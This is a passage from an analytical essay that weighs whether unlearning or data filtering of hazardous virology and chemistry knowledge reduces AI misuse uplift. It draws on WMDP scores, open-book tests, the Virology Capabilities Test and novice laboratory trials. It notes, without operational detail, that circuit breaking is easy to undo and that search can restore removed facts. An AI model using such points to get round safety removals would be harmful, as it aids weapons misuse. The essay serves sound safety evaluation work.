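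The argument only works if the score is low in absolute terms, and current models seldom score that low without intervention. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on WMDP's chemistry questions for Beam, a large model that anyone can download, and for other open models, ranging from 58.6% to 78.2%. Beam's score of 62.4% is low for this group, and the company describes it as limited capability. But a model would get about the same score if it had learned the answers to half the questions and picked at random on the rest, with a 25% chance of being right on each.

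A low score suggests that an ordinary model is generally weak in the subject, but an unlearned model may score low only because of the kind of disruption that RMU seems to cause. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that an unlearned model would give little help with misuse, even though it is meant to reassure people about these models.

### When a search supplies the missing facts

Many AI systems can search the web and use what they find, so their answers don't depend entirely on what the model learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues tested how much this matters for models trained without the hazardous papers. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts in WMDP's biology forget corpus. They instructed it to write questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. They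 then tested each model twice, once without the relevant abstract (closed book) and once with it in the prompt (open book).

The filtered models scored close to chance from memory, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the abstract. Filtering had kept the facts out of the models but left them able to use those facts when someone supplied them. Models with circuit breaking, which disrupts the processing of hazardous text, mostly failed even when the answer was in the prompt, but the team found circuit breaking much easier to undo than filtering.

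In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model probably offers little uplift in these cases, because a person with the same search tool could use it directly. The design of their test supports this claim. If a non-expert can easily answer a question after reading the abstract, a model that answers it does nothing the user couldn't do alone. The result shows that filtered models can answer questions from text they are given, but it doesn't show that they can help an attacker.

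The reply is less convincing when finding and combining papers is harder than reading them. The open-book test gave each model the right abstract and no irrelevant or conflicting papers. A real user would have to know what to look for, choose among hundreds of results and fit several papers together. A model that did this well could help a beginner considerably, even if every paper was public. But a model without any virology might search badly and fail to notice that a paper was unreliable, and removal would then still reduce the help it gave. O'Brien and colleagues did not test this. They could do so by giving filtered and unfiltered models the same search tool, asking questions that require several papers, and comparing the results with those of non-experts who had only the tool.

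Jerry Wei, the Anthropic employee who doubted the value of filtering, expects the problem to grow as AI systems do more of their own research and rely less on what they learned in training. He wrote that Anthropic had also tried filtering this kind of data but found that it did not give enough assurance against misuse. He gave no figures, but the open-book result is consistent with his view.

Tool use also weakens the case for removal when a company runs its own model. To keep the model from reading hazardous papers, the company would need a monitor that recognises them. It could use much the same monitor on the model's answers, so what the model remembered would matter less. This argument doesn't apply to a model that people can download, since nobody can make them keep the monitor. Removal is more valuable for such a model, but its users can also connect it to any search tool they like.

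### When the model works out what is missing

A model might also reconstruct removed knowledge from the knowledge it keeps. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that knows what a cat is and understands "big" and "striped". To stop the model from ever reasoning about tigers, a developer removes that concept perfectly but keeps "big" and "striped", because the model needs them for zebras. A user can still describe a tiger as a big striped cat, and the model can reason about the animal as before.

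The developer could prevent this by removing knowledge of stripes as well, but the model would then lose its knowledge of zebras. Developers would face the same choice repeatedly, since most hazardous knowledge rests on ordinary science. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that even exact unlearning, which leaves a model as if it had never trained on the forget set, isn't enough to control what the model does. They think developers also have to filter requests and answers, but they expect those filters to be imperfect too, partly because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context.

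The paper is an argument without experiments, and its tiger example makes the problem look easier for the user than it often is. In the example, a tiger is just the sum of its features, whereas a finding about how a virus behaves usually came from an experiment and doesn't follow from the definitions of its terms. A model might predict the finding, but that takes something closer to scientific ability than to logic. The user also has to describe the missing concept correctly, and a beginner who could do that would already know a good deal. The objection is therefore strongest for skilled users and for subjects where more of the answers follow from general principles. Chemistry may be one of these subjects, which would be another reason to doubt that it is a good target for unlearning.

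The closed-book half of O'Brien's test provides a little evidence on whether models can work out the removed facts from general biology. The filtered models still knew some general biology, so they should have scored well above chance if this were easy, but they did not. However, these were small models, and they answered directly instead of reasoning at length. A more capable model has more knowledge to start from and can spend much longer on a problem, so the result is weak evidence about the systems that worry developers most.

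### Tests of practical knowledge

Troubleshooting an experiment takes tacit knowledge as well as facts. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025, covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting in virology but excludes explicitly hazardous material. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, two of the organisations involved in WMDP, developed the test.

The test is much harder to pass by guessing than WMDP. In the version that Reflection AI used, each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model has to select all the correct ones and no others. If $S_i$ is the set of correct statements for question $i$ and $\hat{S}_i$ is the set the model selects, its accuracy over $N$ questions is

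$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{S}_i = S_i\right]$$

where the term after the sum is 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise. Four statements allow 16 possible selections, so a random selection is right about 6% of the time. With ten statements, the figure is about 0.1%.

Reflection AI ran this test and several others from SecureBio on Beam and 12 other open models. Unlike the others, the last test in the table has the model work through a multi-step DNA design problem with software tools, and a program checks the result.

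| Test | Expert reference | Beam | Best model | Beam's rank among 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology, 200 questions | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% | 8th |
| Advanced biology, 96 questions | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% | 8th |
| Virology Capabilities Test, 107 questions | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% | Joint 3rd |
| Human pathogens, 100 questions | 31% | 61% | 61% | 1st |
| DNA design with tools, 10 targets | None | 82.1% | 100% | 11th |

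All 13 models beat the expert reference on the human pathogens test, which covers laboratory work with organisms that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that a model built for programming scored about as well as human experts on both the virology and pathogens tests, but no better than other open models.

These scores are harder to dismiss than high WMDP scores, because the questions are closer to what someone would ask in the middle of an experiment. But experts who can do the work scored only 21.1% on the virology questions, so the test captures only part of what makes them competent in a laboratory. Reflection AI also left out 172 of the full test's 279 questions because they require images, and much troubleshooting depends on seeing what has gone wrong.

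Beam ranked first in knowledge of human pathogens but eleventh in the design task, which also suggests that a model can be strong in knowledge and weaker at carrying out a task. The lower rank is imprecise, since there were only ten design targets and five failures in 28 completed attempts, and GLM-5.2, another open model, did very well at both. Still, a developer who removed the facts behind the pathogens test could not be sure that the model had become worse at design, or vice versa.

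### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on how much models help beginners is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with language models blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so the trial measured how much the models could help novices without that safeguard.

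The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together imitated making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless viral vector. The staff gave participants goals but no protocols, and made them identify the right materials in an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

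The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). Measured uplift was therefore minus 1.4 percentage points, a difference well within what chance would produce.

The models seemed to help with some of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and those with models finished about six days sooner on average. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A statistical analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated a 1.42-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a moderate reduction as well as a large increase, though the estimated probability that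 the effect was positive was 85.5%.

The main result does not rule out that models help, because so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the core tasks. The models also date from mid-2025, and participants had just four hours of training in how to use them. In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain their own materials, and did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through from start to finish.

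### What the trial implies for removal

Hong and colleagues compared having a model with not having one, which limits what removal could have achieved for models of that generation. If a model makes success 1.42 times as likely, taking away all of its help lowers a user's chance of success by

$$1 - \frac{1}{1.42} \approx 30\%$$

The credible interval for the effect of removal ranges from a reduction of about 62% in the chance of success to an increase. Unlearning removes only part of a model's help, so its effect should be smaller.

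The clearest benefit to participants was in growing cells, a routine technique that biology students learn and for which the models could give step-by-step instructions. Developers would want to keep this knowledge, and a selective unlearning method would keep it by design. A developer could reduce this kind of help only by removing ordinary laboratory biology, which would seriously harm legitimate users, the same problem that makes broad filtering unattractive.

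The DNA assembly task is better evidence for removal. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with access to models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but they were no better at requesting the right ones. The models' errors seem to have cancelled the advantage of having an assistant, which is the effect that removing the relevant knowledge is meant to have. The comparison is imperfect because the task also required the models to analyse sequences, which is more a skill than a body of facts.

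Other findings suggest that factual knowledge was often not the obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because sterile technique and the appearance of healthy cells are easier to show than to describe. People who used the models more were not more successful at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to see them as less useful, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer, a problem that a test with expert-written questions can't reveal.

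The trial suggests that removing facts from mid-2025 models would have modest benefits, but it doesn't show that the knowledge would stay harmless as models and their users improve. A future user with a better interface and more practice might get much more out of the same knowledge.

### What developers now rely on

Human trials used to be rare in companies' safety assessments. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed a trial for only one of seven developers. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards.

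Reflection AI's assessment of Beam is an example of the shift away from WMDP as evidence of misuse risk. The company used WMDP for chemistry but judged biological risk from SecureBio's newer tests, tasks with tools, refusals and a small trial with people. It rated biological risk as "Limited", the same rating it gave for chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

In the trial, 20 people without scientific training had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. They did no laboratory work. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open model, and an expert graded the plans. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero.

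Reflection AI concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The many zeros fit that conclusion, but the trial had no group without a model, so it can't measure uplift in the usual sense. The outlier also matters more than the small average suggests. If one novice in ten can make substantial progress with a model, the risk comes from that person, and ten participants are far too few to estimate how common such people are.

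The "limited" rating means that Beam does not materially change the threat compared with similar open models. By this standard, Beam can know more than experts about human pathogens and still add little risk, because a dozen other models also know more than experts. Removing the knowledge would therefore do little to improve the company's own rating of Beam. The company filtered the training data to remove personal information and explicit content, and it describes filters for particular harms as future work. For now it relies more on refusals. Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biological requests, the second-highest figure among the 13 models, and answered 97.2% of harmless ones.

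If a developer removes virology knowledge from an open model, an attacker can download a different one. Even if the removal works as intended, it may not reduce misuse unless other developers do the same or the altered model would otherwise have been the most capable one available.

*Section 2*, an outside summary of the safety tests in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a virology trial in which participants using that model made an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6. Yet Mythos Preview scored 57% on the Virology Capabilities Test, only matching or slightly exceeding earlier models. If the summary is accurate, the newer model was noticeably more helpful with little change in measured knowledge. Better planning and explanation could account for the difference, and unlearning a forget set of virology papers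 would not remove those skills.

Anthropic decided that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could not replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team needs to design a new chemical or biological weapon. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees, based on the public evidence, but objects that the decision depends on the subjective judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. It also criticises Anthropic for disclosing no independent assessment of these risks. According to the review, Anthropic already treats several Claude models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons.

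This shift towards new weapons makes removal harder to evaluate. A forget set can include papers on known agents but not on a weapon that doesn't exist. The experts looked for strategic judgement, original ideas and a sound sense of what would work, which are general abilities that drug researchers also want. Removing precursor knowledge might still make a new weapon harder to design, as Li and colleagues hoped when they built WMDP, but none of these assessments tests that.

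In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model than the Mythos series, Anthropic judges that the model gives limited uplift to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons, but says it is uncertain about this. A score on a fixed set of questions would have been more precise, but less relevant to whether the model helps people develop these weapons.

### The missing experiment

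No published study appears to have measured uplift from two otherwise similar models, one with the proxy knowledge and one without. Hong and colleagues compared access to models with no access. Reflection AI compared two models from different companies, which differ in far more than their knowledge of virology. O'Brien and colleagues trained almost ideal pairs, with the same design and amount of training, so differences in their scores can be attributed to the filtered data. But they tested those models only on questions, and the models are too weak and too little trained for conversation to help anyone much.

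A suitable experiment would need at least four groups of novices. Two would use the original model, with and without a search tool, and two would use the altered model under the same conditions. For each search condition $s$, the effect of removal is

$$\Delta_s = P(\text{success} \mid \text{original model}, s) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{altered model}, s)$$

If missing facts matter and search can't replace them, $\Delta_s$ should be positive both with and without the search tool. If search makes up for the loss, $\Delta_s$ should be positive without the tool and close to zero with it. If a lack of facts was never the obstacle, $\Delta_s$ should be close to zero in both conditions. Two more groups with no model, one with the search tool and one without, would show how much uplift there was to remove.

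Such a trial would be expensive if it counted only complete successes. If 10% of people succeeded with the original model and 5% with the altered one, researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each group would be nearly three times the size of Hong's whole trial. Counting how many steps each person completes would give more information per participant. A planning exercise on paper would be cheaper still, but it would not test the practical skill that may matter most.

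The task could be a specialised but harmless laboratory technique. Researchers could collect the papers on it as a forget set and remove that knowledge from one copy of a capable model. They should also give participants a neighbouring task that the altered model ought to handle as well as before, because a model that fails whenever the subject's vocabulary appears would also give everyone less help. They could include every relevant paper and write test questions about the exact knowledge they wanted to remove, neither of which is possible for weapons. If removal made no difference to novices even under these favourable conditions, there would be little reason to expect removing proxy knowledge to work.
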